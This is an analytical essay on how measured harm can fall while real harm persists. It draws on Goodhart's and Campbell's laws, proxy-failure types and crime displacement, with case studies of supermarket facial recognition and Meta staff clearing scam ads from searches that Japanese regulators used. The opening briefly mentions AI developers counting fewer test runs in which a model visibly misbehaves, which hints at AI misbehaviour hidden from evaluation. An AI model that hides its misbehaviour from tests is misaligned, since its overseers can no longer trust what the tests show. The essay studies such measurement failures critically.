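# When AI systems reduce the measured symptom and leave the underlying problem

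## How a number can fall while the harm does not

Organisations use artificial intelligence to reduce numbers used to measure harm. A supermarket wants fewer thefts in its incident log, a social media company wants fewer scam advertisements to appear in a search, a bank wants less reported fraud, and an AI developer wants fewer test runs in which a model visibly misbehaves. When the number falls, the organisation tends to announce that the harm has fallen. It may well have, but the number can also fall because the harm moved somewhere nobody was counting, or because people recorded less of it. Economists, criminologists and evaluators of public programmes encountered this problem decades ago, and most of the terms for it come from them.

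A shop might log 100 thefts in one year, install an AI camera system, and log 70 the next, a fall of 30%. These figures are invented but plausible. Sainsbury's, the British supermarket chain, reported a 46% reduction from a trial of facial recognition in two stores. The fall in the shop's figures could have more than one explanation.

The log is consistent with three explanations. People may have stolen less, they may have stolen just as much but from the shop across the road, or the thefts may have continued as before while fewer of them were logged. Suppose that 200 thefts a year take place in the shop. If staff used to record half of them and now record 35% because they assume the cameras do the logging, the total falls from 100 to 70 even though just as much is stolen. Campbell (1976), in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, observed that new administrations that start new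 programmes also tend to change how they keep records, which often makes the figures impossible to interpret. A shop that buys a system that does its own logging likewise changes its security and its record-keeping at the same time.

An evaluator can sometimes test whether a number fell only because fewer cases were recorded. Campbell gives the example of Denmark, where reported sex offences fell after the state lifted restrictions on pornography. Kutchinsky saw that reports could have fallen without any drop in offences, because citizens might have become less likely to complain and police less likely to act on complaints. He studied the attitudes of both groups over time and concluded that child molestation, at least, had actually fallen.

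The shop's figure may also have fallen because an ordinary year followed a bad one. Managers tend to buy security after a bad year. Campbell calls the result a regression artifact. In an unstable series, the points after an extreme one tend to lie closer to the general trend, whether or not anyone intervenes. If μ is the long-run average, x the bad year's figure, and ρ the share of a deviation that carries over from one year to the next, then the expected figure for the following year is μ + ρ(x − μ). With an average of 70 and no carry-over, the best forecast after a year of 100 is 70, even without cameras. If half of the deviation carries over, the forecast is 85, so half of a fall from 100 to 70 would be expected anyway.

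### From cause to record

These explanations are easier to keep apart if one lays the matter out as a chain:

cause → underlying harm → recorded symptom

In the shop, the cause is whatever leads people to steal there, such as an addiction, a ready market for stolen spirits, or an open shelf by the door. The underlying harm is the damage people want to reduce, wherever it occurs and whether or not anyone records it. The symptom measure is the recorded number people use to judge the deployment, here the number of entries in one shop's log. It is a proxy, meaning a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing that matters.

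An intervention can act at any point in this chain, and the log may look the same each time. If the police close down the market for stolen spirits, people have less reason to steal, so thefts and log entries both fall, and the log still tracks theft as well as it did before. If a guard alerted by the cameras stops people at the door, thefts and log entries fall in this shop, but the people the guard turns away still have the same reason to steal when they reach the next one. If the manager tells staff to stop recording thefts worth less than £20, log entries fall but the harm does not, and anyone who compares next year's log with earlier ones will draw the wrong conclusion.

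If H is the number of thefts in the shop and r is the share that staff or cameras record, the log contains L = rH thefts. The log falls by 30% if theft falls by 30% and the recorded share stays the same. It also falls by 30% if theft is steady but the recorded share drops by 30%, or if theft *rises* by 10% and the recorded share drops by about 36%. H covers only this shop, so thefts across the road are not counted.

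### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Two laws from the 1970s describe what happens to a number when people put pressure on it. The British economist Charles Goodhart describes the origin of his in *Goodhart's law* (2018). Central banks had begun to use monetary targets, and each tended to pick the measure of the money supply that had so far had the steadiest relation to national income, and hence to inflation. By 1975 many of these relations had broken down, and in most countries the breakdown was worst for the measure the bank had picked. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". He meant this as a "humorous, throwaway line", based on some limited observation and no deeper analysis.

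The best-known version of the law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, is a restatement Goodhart credits to Strathern (1997). The original is more exact because it describes a relation between two quantities. The shop's log can still count entries correctly when the number of entries is no longer a reliable guide to thefts. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart’s Law?*, points out that such a relation can be genuine and still depend heavily on the institutions in place when the data were collected. Goodhart also makes a point that applies directly to deployers. Authorities that have set a target want to show that they met it, so they may adjust their own conduct or look away when the people they regulate manipulate the outcome.

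Campbell's law has two halves. The more people use a quantitative social indicator for decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more likely it is "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". He admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal, though he took it seriously. Some American police departments, under pressure over the proportion of crimes they solved, failed to record complaints or delayed recording them until they had a solution. According to studies Campbell cites, the main effect of President Nixon's crackdown on crime was the underrecording of crimes and their reclassification as less serious ones. Campbell's example for the second half was a school experiment in Texarkana that paid contractors according to gains in pupils' test scores. The contractors taught the answers to particular items on the final test, so the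 pupils got worse teaching as well as misleading scores. He also noticed that people in Chicago trusted the census more than the vote count, although the vote had far more safeguards. He thought they were right, because until recently nobody had used the census to make decisions.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Neither law explains how the collapse happens. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, but warns that the older laws were never formal enough to match these categories neatly. In its model, a regulator, meaning anyone who steers a system, cares about a goal G but can see only a metric M, and keeps whatever scores above some threshold on M. A Goodhart effect occurs when this optimisation destroys the statistical relationship between M and G.

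*Regressional* failure comes from noise. Suppose that a chain tests cameras in 200 shops and treats the ten with the steepest falls in logged theft as models. Each shop's result is its true effect plus luck (M = G + noise), so the top ten probably owe part of their results to luck. If true effects and luck are normally distributed with equal variance, and the average fall is 10%, then a shop that shows a 30% fall has an expected true fall of only 20%. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this the only unavoidable variant, because every inexact metric contains some noise.

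*Extremal* failure occurs when selection reaches extreme cases where the usual relationship does not hold. Suppose that across ordinary shops, short logs do go with little theft. The chain therefore looks for the shops with the shortest logs and finds three with no entries, because nobody there keeps a log.

In *causal* failure, the regulator's own action breaks the link between the metric and the goal. For example, a manager who wants to spare the staff false alarms raises the confidence level at which the camera system logs a theft, and the log shrinks. The manager has intervened on an intermediary, a variable that lies between the harm and its record. If the intervention holds the intermediary completely fixed, the metric and the goal become independent. The link can break even if the manager has misunderstood nothing.

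*Adversarial* failure involves other people with their own goals. Thieves learn that the cameras react to open bags and start using prams instead. Manheim and Garrabrant call it a cobra effect when the regulator creates the motive, after the (possibly apocryphal) story that the British in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, which encouraged people to breed them. A chain that pays its managers a bonus for short logs runs the same risk.

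Only the adversarial variant requires people to adapt. Regressional and extremal failures can arise from selection on the metric alone, and causal failure from the regulator's own intervention. The four often occur together, and people who adapt can exploit any of the other three. Still, a deployer that is convinced its staff are honest and thieves are unobservant has addressed only one of the four mechanisms.

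### Where the harm can go

Thieves can adapt to a camera by fooling it or by going elsewhere. Displacement occurs when an intervention prevents harm in one place, time, form or group but causes it to reappear in another. Hesseling (1994), in *Displacement*, a review of 55 publications, cautions that crime nearby may also rise for other reasons, such as a general trend, and that researchers who overlook this will overestimate displacement.

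The usual list of forms of displacement goes back to Thomas Reppetto (1976). Gabor (1981), in *The Crime Displacement Hypothesis*, and Hesseling both adopt his five types. Other writers add a change of offender, but the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Defining Displacement* argues that this is replacement rather than displacement, because a new person has taken the place of one who stopped. The first five examples below come from Hesseling's review; the sixth is invented.

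| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Place | After four London Underground stations got cameras, some thefts and robberies moved to stations without them |
| Time | During a campaign in Plymouth that urged drivers to lock their cars, some car crime moved to the early hours |
| Target | When new cars in England had to have steering locks, thieves took fewer new cars, and the risk to older cars almost doubled |
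| Method | After London post offices put up security screens, robbers turned to threats with firearms at the screen |
| Type of offence | After a housing estate fitted security devices on its ground floors, vehicle thefts and burglaries of garages rose |
| Offender | The police arrest one shoplifter and another takes over the same shops |

Offenders can combine these. A burglar may change neighbourhood, tools and hours at once, which makes displacement hard to find. Clarke and Weisburd (1994), in *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits*, quote the criminologist Ken Pease on the extreme case, in which some burglars turn to robbery, some to cheque fraud and some to dealing drugs. Even if every prevented burglary were replaced by another crime, the normal variation in the crime figures would hide the effect.

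Displacement also need not be complete, or even bad on balance. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing describes an area with 100 fewer crimes and a neighbouring area with 50 more, which leaves 50 fewer overall. The net effect is the change in harm where the deployer acted plus the change that the action caused everywhere else. Displacement is benign if the new crimes do less harm than the old ones would have done, and malign if they do more, for instance because their victims are more vulnerable.

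A measure can also miss harm when nobody is trying to evade it. *Measuring the right thing* (Buijsman and Veluwenkamp, 2025) describes navigation apps that optimised each driver's journey time and sent traffic down local roads to avoid highway delays. Average journey times rose, and so did traffic in residential streets. The apps measured only individual trips, while the harm fell on other drivers and on the people who lived along the route.

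An intervention can also have benefits beyond the places, people, crimes or periods it targets, which Clarke and Weisburd proposed calling "diffusion of benefits". They distinguish two processes, deterrence and discouragement. In deterrence, offenders overestimate how far the risk extends. A bus company in the north of England put live cameras on two of its 80 double-deckers and dummies on three more, and vandalism dropped sharply across the whole fleet, apparently because local children could not tell which buses had cameras. At the University of Surrey, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, thefts and vandalism in the car parks fell from 138 to 65 in the year after a camera went up, and fell as much in the one car park it did not cover. In discouragement, the reward no longer seems worth the effort. On one British estate, removing coin-fed gas and electricity meters from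 homes that had already been burgled reduced burglary across the estate, since burglars could no longer count on finding a box of cash.

Diffusion can mislead anyone who uses the shop across the road as a comparison. If theft falls there as well, the cameras will seem to have had no effect, even though they may have prevented twice as much theft as their owner thinks. Clarke and Weisburd suspect that evaluators have made this mistake. When thefts and robberies fell at London Underground stations near the ones with cameras, researchers at the time treated the drop as a coincidence that complicated their study.

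### Relief and cure

Treating a symptom can be worthwhile even when its cause remains. A painkiller does not mend a broken wrist, but the patient is right to want one. A guard who prevents an assault on a cashier has helped the cashier, even if the assailant's reasons for attacking persist.

People also disagree about what counts as a cause. Gabor describes a "hydraulic" model of crime, in which offenders respond compulsively to their biological, psychological or social conditions. On that model a lock or a camera can only deflect the response, so all such measures treat symptoms. The opposing view is that an easy opportunity is one of the causes of a theft. Looking back in 2012 on his early work, Clarke explained that reducing opportunity should reduce crime without moving it if opportunity is a cause, but should only move crime if opportunity determines just when and where it takes place.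 *Opportunity Makes the Thief* (Felson and Clarke, 1998) concludes that opportunity is a cause. Clarke and Weisburd's position is less absolute. They hold that offenders will switch when another crime yields roughly the same benefit without a disproportionate increase in risk or effort, which would explain why few motorcycle thieves in Germany turned to bicycles once riders had to wear helmets. The open shelf by the door is therefore one of the causes of theft, at least for people who would not have looked for another opportunity.

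The deployer makes the mistake when it reports a drop in the measured symptom as a reduction in the underlying problem. Whether it also gave the system the wrong goal, a specification failure, is a separate question. The log is enough to support "We logged 30% fewer thefts in this shop," which is a claim about a symptom measure. To say "Theft in this shop fell by 30%," the deployer also has to assume that the share of thefts recorded stayed the same. To say "The cameras cut theft in this shop by 30%," it has to assume further that the year before was not unusually bad, and to say "The cameras prevented 30 thefts," that none of the 30 happened across the road instead.

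## Facial recognition against repeat shoplifters in supermarkets

Foodstuffs North Island, a New Zealand co-operative whose members own and run more than 300 supermarkets, has tried a system similar to the invented shop's cameras. It used facial recognition in 25 of its stores from 8 February to 7 September 2024, and an outside evaluator compared them with other stores. The evaluator estimated that serious harm fell by 16% in the stores using facial recognition. Sainsbury's has since reported a fall almost three times as large, from a much smaller trial about which it has published much less.

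### From watchlist to approach

The Foodstuffs system does not detect theft. It recognises people whom staff have already identified as offenders, so a first-time thief walks past it unnoticed. Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial Recognition Technology Privacy Impact Assessment Report* (2026) sets out the current procedure:

1. After an incident, staff take the person's image from the store's CCTV footage and add it to a watchlist. Two trained employees must first agree that the person qualifies. Assault, threats, damage to property, theft of high-value items and defying a trespass notice (a formal ban from the store) all count, and so does helping an offender. Staff may not list anyone under 18. Offenders stay on the list for up to two years, accomplices for three months.
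2. Cameras capture the face of everyone who comes in, and the software converts each image into a biometric template, a digital signature of the face.
3. The software compares the template with those on that store's own watchlist. If no match reaches 93%, it deletes the image and the template within 60 seconds.
4. If a match does reach 93%, the software sends an alert. Two trained employees check the match, and unless both are satisfied they take no action.
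5. Once both have confirmed the match, staff decide how to respond. They may just keep an eye on the person, or they may walk up and ask them to leave. Afterwards they record what happened.

With a higher threshold, fewer innocent shoppers set off an alert, but more people on the watchlist go undetected. Warner reports in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* that Foodstuffs started the trial with a threshold of 90% and raised it to 92.5% during the trial.

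New Zealand's Office of the Privacy Commissioner ran an inquiry alongside the trial and counted 225,972,004 face scans, including repeat scans of the same people. These produced 1,742 alerts, about one for every 130,000 scans, and 1,208 confirmed matches. Staff approached the person after about half of the alerts. According to interim results from Foodstuffs North Island, they only watched the person in about a quarter of cases and did nothing in another quarter. The information from the cameras prevents harm only if an employee acts on it or an offender expects that someone will.

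### What the evaluator estimated

Foodstuffs hired Scarlatti, an analytics firm, to design and evaluate the trial. Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial recognition trial reduces harm by 16%, justifies use* (2024) summarises the final evaluation. Serious harmful behaviour, which covers assaults, abuse and other aggressive or disorderly conduct, fell by an estimated 16%. This meant about 100 events were avoided, or 115 by Foodstuffs' later count. Scarlatti's director, Adam Barker, attributed about half of the reduction to staff approaching repeat offenders before they could do more harm, and the rest to offenders being deterred from coming back.

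If 115 events are 16% of what would otherwise have happened, Scarlatti must have expected about 720 events in the 25 stores over seven months, or 29 per store. The cameras would then have prevented four or five events at each store.

The expected 720 incidents are hard to reconcile with figures that Foodstuffs had published before. The interim estimate was 130 incidents avoided. Consumer NZ pointed out in *Foodstuffs North Island's facial recognition trial* that Foodstuffs had reported the same number of assault or abuse incidents across *all* 320 of its stores in the six months from October 2023 to March 2024. Consumer NZ asked how many incidents the company had expected in the trial stores, and Foodstuffs did not answer. The most charitable explanation is that Foodstuffs counted different things in the evaluation and in its earlier figures. The evaluation included disorderly conduct, and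 the trial stores may have logged events that other stores let pass. If so, the 16% is a percentage of something much broader than the assaults featured in the publicity.

The estimate also depends on how well Scarlatti could judge what would have happened without facial recognition. Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial Recognition Technology Trial* (2024) describes a plan to compare up to 25 stores that had the system with at least 25 comparable stores that did not. Scoop's *Foodstuffs North Island’s Facial Recognition Trial Ends With Early Results Showing Success*, a copy of the company's interim announcement with notes on method, adds that stores log incidents in Auror, a retail crime platform. The comparison therefore relied on careful logging by staff in stores that did not benefit from the trial.

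In *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*, a critical guest post that cites the Commissioner's full inquiry report, Sagen writes that the control stores lost enthusiasm and stopped reporting regularly. The study became a non-random comparison of how outcomes changed over time. Sagen's conclusion that the trial failed seems too strong, because the errors could run in either direction. If control stores log fewer incidents, they appear to improve, and the cameras look less effective than they are. By the company's interim account, the trial stores had also become about 40% better than the control stores at recognising banned people, and a store that recognises more of them will tend to record more breaches of its bans.

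Comparing the trial stores with their own past could overstate the cameras' effect. Foodstuffs planned the trial after a bad period, with recorded incidents in May and June 2023 up 59% on a year earlier, so some improvement might have come anyway. But crime across the chain kept rising, and its stores recorded 4,933 incidents from July to September 2024, 41% more than in the same quarter of 2023. The trial stores probably did better than they would have without the cameras, though the 16% figure is less certain than the phrase "controlled trial" suggests.

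### When an offender does not return

Suppose a man steals spirits from one of the 25 stores, staff put him on the watchlist, and the cameras never match his face again. He may have given up stealing, or he may be stealing spirits from the supermarket down the road. In both cases, the first store records no further matches. Deterrence and displacement can also be the same event, because a man deterred from entering the first store may steal from the second instead.

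The design of the Foodstuffs system makes it easy for a barred offender to move to another store. Each store keeps its own watchlist and does not share it, even with stores that use the same cameras. If he walks into another of the 25 stores, the software compares his face with a list he is not on and sends no alert. The separate lists are a privacy safeguard, and the Commissioner treated the safeguards as a key factor in finding that the trial complied with the Privacy Act. But with separate lists, the chain cannot use its cameras to follow barred offenders between stores, so it cannot use them to find out how many have moved.

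The half of the avoided events that Barker credits to staff could also have moved to other stores, since a person whom staff turn away from one store can try another. If half of the 115 avoided events reappeared elsewhere, the net reduction was about 58. If some of them moved to the control stores, the comparison counted those twice, as a fall in the trial stores and a rise in the control stores.

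Benefits could also have spread to other stores, since offenders may not know that the watchlists are separate and the trial got a lot of publicity. Recorded crime across all the stores fell by 8% in the second quarter of 2024, and serious incidents fell by 42%. The company's chief executive, Chris Quin, suggested that the "well-publicised" trial might have helped. But total incidents rose by nearly 5% in the next quarter. One quarter's fall was weak evidence that benefits had spread, and little of that evidence remains after the later rise.

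Scarlatti found no detectable change in sales at the trial stores relative to other Foodstuffs stores, which suggests that few customers went elsewhere to avoid the cameras. The company's summary does not report whether offenders did, and neither does the regulator's summary, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *FRT Inquiry* (2025). The regulator's summary describes the system as effective during the trial and does not mention displacement. It advises "a degree of caution" because the technology lacks training data for the New Zealand population and may be biased. According to the law firm Buddle Findlay's *Privacy Commissioner Finds Foodstuffs' Use Of Facial Recognition Technology Justified*, the full inquiry report advises businesses to audit such systems for "unintended outcomes", a term that would cover increased theft at nearby shops.

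Foodstuffs South Island, a sister co-operative, instead compares faces with a centrally managed watchlist of high-risk offenders, according to Biometric Update's *Foodstuffs releases privacy assessment for FRT trial in NZ grocery stores*. Foodstuffs South Island's *Facial Recognition* reports that a three-month trial in three Christchurch stores, which ended in January 2026, produced 531 confirmed matches, and that repeat offenders were less likely to return to stores with the system. That is about 59 matches per store per month, compared with seven in the North Island. The Christchurch stores may have had more known offenders, but a central list would also produce more matches because it can include people who offended elsewhere. A chain with such a list could count how many people barred from one store turn up at another.

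### Two years on, and the rest of the chain

Foodstuffs North Island kept the cameras running after the trial, and in August 2026 it published new estimates from its evaluator for the whole period up to early July. According to these estimates, the system prevented 369 serious incidents and reduced serious harm by 13%, shoplifting by 23% and breaches of trespass notices by 31%. If serious harm fell by 16% during the trial and by 13% over the whole period, the reduction after the trial must have been about 12%. Deterrence may have begun to wear off, as Sagen warns it tends to with cameras. But the company gives no margin of error for either estimate, and the four-point difference could easily be noise.

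In the same document, the totals for all of the co-operative's stores went up. In 2025 the stores recorded 7,257 harmful events, a category that includes assault, threats, breaches of trespass notices, burglary and robbery. That was 5.9% more than in 2024. Including thefts, the total was 18,217, up 3.4%. By subtraction, thefts alone rose by about 2%.

The chain's totals cannot show whether harm moved from the stores with cameras to the stores without. A reduction of 369 incidents in 29 months is about 150 a year, or 2% of the harmful events that the chain records annually. The cameras would have lowered the chain's total by about 2% if none of this harm moved to its other stores, and not at all if all of it did. Recorded events rose by some 400 in 2025, for whatever reason, and a change of that size would hide a difference of 150. The rise therefore neither refutes the 13% figure nor demonstrates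 displacement, though it does show that recorded harm has not fallen across the chain as a whole.

Displacement would be far easier to see in the stores closest to those with cameras. The average store in the chain records about 24 harmful events a year. If 150 events moved to the 25 nearest stores, each would record six more on average, a rise of a quarter. Foodstuffs could look for such a rise because all its stores log incidents on one platform, but it would still miss offenders who went to a rival chain or a corner shop.

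Offenders now have fewer supermarkets to go to that don't use facial recognition. The two Foodstuffs co-operatives had installed the system permanently in 28 supermarkets by early 2026, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Facial recognition tech trialled at Briscoes, Rebel Sport*, and another large retailer, Briscoes Group, was halfway through a year-long trial in 18 stores. Any theft the systems displace will increasingly fall on shops that cannot afford them.

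### Sainsbury's and Facewatch

The British trial began in September 2025 in two stores, one in Sydenham, south London, and one in Bath. The following January, Sainsbury's announced in *We must put safety first in our stores* (2026) that theft, harm, aggression and antisocial behaviour in those stores had fallen by 46% and that 92% of offenders had not returned.

The announcement mentions no control stores and omits both the number of incidents at the two stores and the period the company compared them with. A 46% drop could mean a fall from 1,300 incidents to 700 or from 13 to 7, and the smaller fall could happen by luck. With two stores, a few months of data and no reported controls, the figure is much weaker evidence than the 16% from New Zealand, even though it is nearly three times as large.

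The 92% figure needs to be compared with the share of offenders who would have stayed away without the cameras. Many people who steal from a supermarket would not return within a few weeks anyway. If 80% would have stayed away regardless, the cameras cut the share who returned from 20% to 8%, which would be a strong effect, but if 92% would have, the cameras did not reduce returns. The figure also depends on how long offenders had to return, and someone whom staff listed in December had only a few weeks before the announcement. Sainsbury's does not specify whether it counts returns by the system's alerts. If it does, an offender who came back with a covered face counts as having stayed away.

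Unlike the North Island design, the system Sainsbury's uses, from the British company Facewatch, compares shoppers with a database that includes people suspected of offences at other shops in its network, according to Biometric Update's *Sainsbury’s triples Facewatch facial recognition deployment across UK stores*. The network also includes Budgens convenience stores. A thief who leaves Sainsbury's for another member shop may therefore set off an alert there, which makes it harder to move within the network and relatively more attractive to move to shops outside it.

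Facewatch could also measure some of this movement. In May 2026 it sent its members 55,462 alerts that a known offender had entered. The alerts show that many listed people still visit shops in the network, however many avoid the particular Sainsbury's that listed them. The total is not a measure of crime, because it grows with every shop and face that Facewatch adds. Facewatch's chief executive estimates that the company helped British retailers prevent £64 million of theft in a year. Any theft that moved to shops outside the network would reduce the net saving.

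Sainsbury's seems aware that neighbouring stores matter. When it extended the system to five more London stores in January 2026, it said one reason was to understand what happens "when several stores in the same area adopt it at the same time". This could show whether offenders had been moving from one Sainsbury's to the next, but not whether they now steal from the independent grocer between them, unless someone also counts thefts there. Sainsbury's has kept expanding the system without waiting to find out. By July 2026 it was live in more than 55 stores, and the company planned to add another 150 before Christmas.

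### National figures on shop theft

Sainsbury's introduced its results by saying that retail crime was rising across the UK. National figures are an obvious way to check this claim, and any suggestion that cameras have begun to reverse the rise, but they can be very misleading.

The British Retail Consortium (BRC), the trade body for large retailers, surveys its members each year. Its 2023/24 survey put customer theft at more than 20 million incidents and £2.2 billion in losses, according to the police-run National Business Crime Centre (NBCC). The next survey gave 5.5 million detected incidents and losses of nearly £400 million, according to Newswav's *Warning issued as violence and abuse against retail workers*. Because the second count is of detected incidents, the apparent fall of almost three quarters in a year may not mean that shop theft fell by that much.

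The British Retail Consortium (BRC, 2026) says it updated its survey to better reflect the issues facing retailers, and its newer theft figure covers only thefts that shops detected. The BRC warned that many incidents go undetected and that the true cost was probably much higher. Another trade body, the Association of Convenience Stores, counted 5.8 million thefts in 2025 in convenience stores alone (Convenience Store, 2026). That is more than the BRC's total for its own members, so the two bodies almost certainly count thefts differently.

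Other measures changed very little. Police in England and Wales recorded 507,086 shoplifting offences in the year to March 2026, according to BRC's *Retail crime edges down as industry takes stronger action*. Retail Technology Innovation Hub's *BRC Opinium crime research* describes a poll in which the share of people who had witnessed shoplifting hardly changed.

| Measure | Earlier | Later | Change |
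|---|---|---|---|
| Thefts in the BRC survey | Over 20 million (2023/24) | 5.5 million detected (2024/25) | Not comparable |
| Thefts from convenience stores | 6.2 million (2024) | 5.8 million (2025) | Down about 6% |
| Shoplifting offences recorded by police | Roughly 530,000 (year to March 2025) | 507,086 (year to March 2026) | Down 4% |
| People who had witnessed shoplifting | 24% | 23% | Almost none |

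The police figures are easier to compare between the two years because nobody redesigned them, but they cover a small part of the problem. The police recorded about one theft for every eleven that BRC members detected. When the recorded share is that low, a slight change in reporting can produce the entire 4% fall. Recent pressure has probably increased reporting, though. The BRC blames poor police attendance in earlier years for widespread underreporting, sees signs of improvement, and is urging its members to report every incident. If more of them now do, theft may have fallen by more than 4%.

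The BRC also reports that violence and abuse against shop workers fell from 2,000 incidents a day to 1,600. The fall may well be real, and the BRC credits better policing and heavy spending on security. But the BRC had just changed the survey that produced the lower figure, so this comparison is as doubtful as the one for theft. In convenience stores, incidents of theft and verbal abuse both fell in 2025 while the estimated cost of crime rose from £316 million to £354 million, so even a consistent count of incidents does not necessarily track the damage.

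On these figures, shop theft in Britain was probably level or slightly down by early 2026, but they don't show whether facial recognition contributed. Sainsbury's had the system in only two stores when it announced its 46% figure.

### The case for the cameras and the case against

Retailers' strongest argument is that facial recognition protects their staff. Sainsbury's cites a survey by the shop workers' union Usdaw in which 77% of shop workers had suffered verbal abuse and more than half had received threats. An employee who is alerted to a violent customer can keep their distance or call a colleague. Foodstuffs adds that, according to its stores, the police do not attend thefts worth less than NZ$1,000, which leaves managers with little except the power to ban people. Bans are hard to enforce when guards have to recognise people from memory.

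The other argument is that a few people do much of the harm. Repeat offenders committed 47% of the incidents that Foodstuffs stores recorded from 2023 to 2025, and 58% in the stores with facial recognition. The cameras may account for some of the difference, because a store can count someone as a repeat offender only if it recognises them. Even so, if repeat offenders commit roughly half of all incidents, a tool aimed at them targets a large part of the problem. However, the North Island stores are not allowed to put anyone under 18 on a watchlist, and Biometric Update, citing the broadcaster RNZ, reports that teenagers are the worst repeat offenders in Foodstuffs stores.

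Critics reply that the cameras do not address the reasons for theft. Sagen points to unemployment, the cost of living and the upheaval of the pandemic, and argues that governments have failed to address the policies behind poverty and desperation. The argument is plausible, but Sagen offers no data on how much shop theft comes from need. The published trial results also do not separate people who steal because they are poor or addicted from people who steal to resell. Motive matters for displacement, because someone who needs money for drugs is more likely to try the next shop than someone who took an easy opportunity.

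The BRC, which represents retailers, describes organised gangs that "systematically target one store after another across the country". A single store's watchlist can do little against thieves who never planned to come back, and they would be recorded as "did not return" even without cameras. A shared list such as Facewatch's is better suited to these gangs, but it leaves the market for stolen goods intact. The BRC names online resale platforms as one of the gaps the gangs exploit.

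A shared list also spreads mistakes. Big Brother Watch, a British civil liberties group, accuses Sainsbury's and Facewatch of adding customers to secret watchlists without due process, and says it regularly hears from innocent people whom shops have accused or blacklisted. Sainsbury's answers that the system is 99.98% accurate and that trained staff review every alert. It does not specify how it calculated that percentage. If it meant that the software gets 99.98% of all scans right, a trial with as many scans as the one in New Zealand would produce about 45,000 errors.

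In New Zealand, Scarlatti found nine cases in which staff approached the wrong person, including two in which they asked the person to leave. It attributed all nine to human failure. Foodstuffs compared its mistakes with the total of 1,742 alerts and announced that it had been right more than 98% of the time. Consumer NZ had already objected to this method when only five mistakes were known, because an alert can lead to this kind of mistake only if staff approach someone. It estimated that staff had made about 875 approaches, which would make nine mistakes roughly one in 97. The true number of mistakes may be higher. According to Sagen, the inquiry report lists up to 13 failures of the checking process and another 104 cases in which the store's notes were unclear or incomplete. Nobody can now tell how many of those 104 cases were real mistakes, though it may be only a few.

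One of the people staff misidentified was a Māori woman in Rotorua. iStart's *Fighting violence with facial recognition* reports that they banned her from the store even though she had shown them identification, and that she took her case to the Human Rights Review Tribunal. Foodstuffs collected no data on the ethnicity of the people it misidentified, so the trial cannot show whether this happened to Māori and Pacific shoppers more often than to other shoppers. The Commissioner's Māori Reference Panel opposed using the technology in supermarkets.

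Barker judged that the benefits outweighed these risks. Avoiding about 100 serious incidents with nine wrongful approaches supports that judgment reasonably well, provided the incidents did not move elsewhere. However, the two numbers come from different records. Stores log what offenders do to staff and customers, and wrongly throwing out a shopper does not count as a serious incident. According to Sagen, the evaluator thought the system most likely increases false approaches because staff approach more people. The 16% does not include this harm to innocent people.

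## Scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, lets anyone search the ads it is running, which should allow outsiders to check for scams. Japanese regulators ran such searches to judge how well the company was fighting scams. In 2024 Meta staff began running the same searches and deleting the scams they found, and within months they were finding none.

This became public through a series of Reuters articles in November and December 2025, based on internal Meta documents. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints the series, and Interaksyon's *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026) carries the last article in full. Meta spokesman Andy Stone says the documents present a selective view that distorts the company's approach.

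In late 2024 Meta projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of its revenue that year, or $16 billion. Stone calls that estimate rough and too inclusive. Another Meta manager, Rima Amin, put real scams at perhaps 3–4% of revenue, which comes to between $5 billion and $7 billion, according to The Media Leader's *Meta admits revenue from fraud and scam ads ‘might’ have accounted for* (2026). Meta staff had separately estimated that the company earned about $7 billion a year from ads with clear signs of fraud, so the two estimates are closer than the public argument suggests.

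### How a scam ad reaches its audience

Jeff Horwitz, one of the two Reuters reporters, tried the process himself in November 2025. He created ads offering a return of 10% a week, which compounds to more than 14,000% a year. The ads appeared in the feeds of more than 20,000 people.

A client can buy most ads with only a user account, which requires an email address or phone number, a name and a birthdate. Unless Meta requires verification, nobody checks these details, and an advertiser that Meta bans can sign up again. Horwitz rented his accounts from small agencies that resell access from larger ones, mostly Chinese. The agencies asked whether he planned to follow Meta's rules. When he said no, they charged him a slightly higher commission. Meta's software then offered to improve his ads and generated ten variants, which he declined. The variants included new text about escaping a life lived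 "paycheck to paycheck".

Software also does the first screening, by estimating the probability that an advertiser is committing fraud. Meta bans the advertiser only if the estimate is at least 95%. Like the 93% match that Foodstuffs requires, this threshold protects more innocent people but misses more offenders. If 1,000 advertisers are each accurately rated as 90% likely to be fraudsters, about 900 of them are, but Meta bans none, which spares the 100 or so honest ones. Instead, it charges suspects more in its advertising auctions, which it calls a penalty bid. Stone says that tests after the surcharge began showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue. However, Meta earns more from each scam ad that still wins an auction.

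When the software flags an ad from an ordinary account, it often takes the ad down at once. If the ad comes through one of Meta's large Chinese agency partners, it keeps running until an employee reviews it, which can take days or never happen. Horwitz's ads started going live within 20 minutes. A second look by staff protects innocent shoppers in the supermarkets, but Meta staff wrote that the delay here gave scammers enough time to achieve their aims.

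The advertiser chooses the countries where an ad runs, and software decides who sees it by running an auction and matching ads to users' interests. Someone who clicks on one scam ad is therefore likely to see more.

Finally, the ad appears in the Ad Library, a public database that Meta launched in 2018. Anyone can search it by keyword and report what they find, but Meta decides what counts as a violation. When police in Singapore sent Meta 146 examples of scams, its staff judged that only 23% broke its rules as written. The others included ads for fake concert tickets and job offers from people posing as major technology companies. A count of rule-breaking ads can therefore leave out many scams.

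### The clean-up in Japan

Meta feared that Japan would soon force it to verify every advertiser's identity. It began removing scam ads and also tried to make such ads harder for regulators to find.

Meta staff knew that Japanese regulators treated a search of the Ad Library as a "simple test" of the company's efforts. They identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used most to find scams, ran those searches repeatedly, and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. Eventually they found fewer than 100 such ads in a week, and none on the last four days of that week. Fumiaki Kobayashi, a legislator from the ruling party, told a local outlet that fraudulent ads were already decreasing. Japan did not impose the verification rules Meta had feared.

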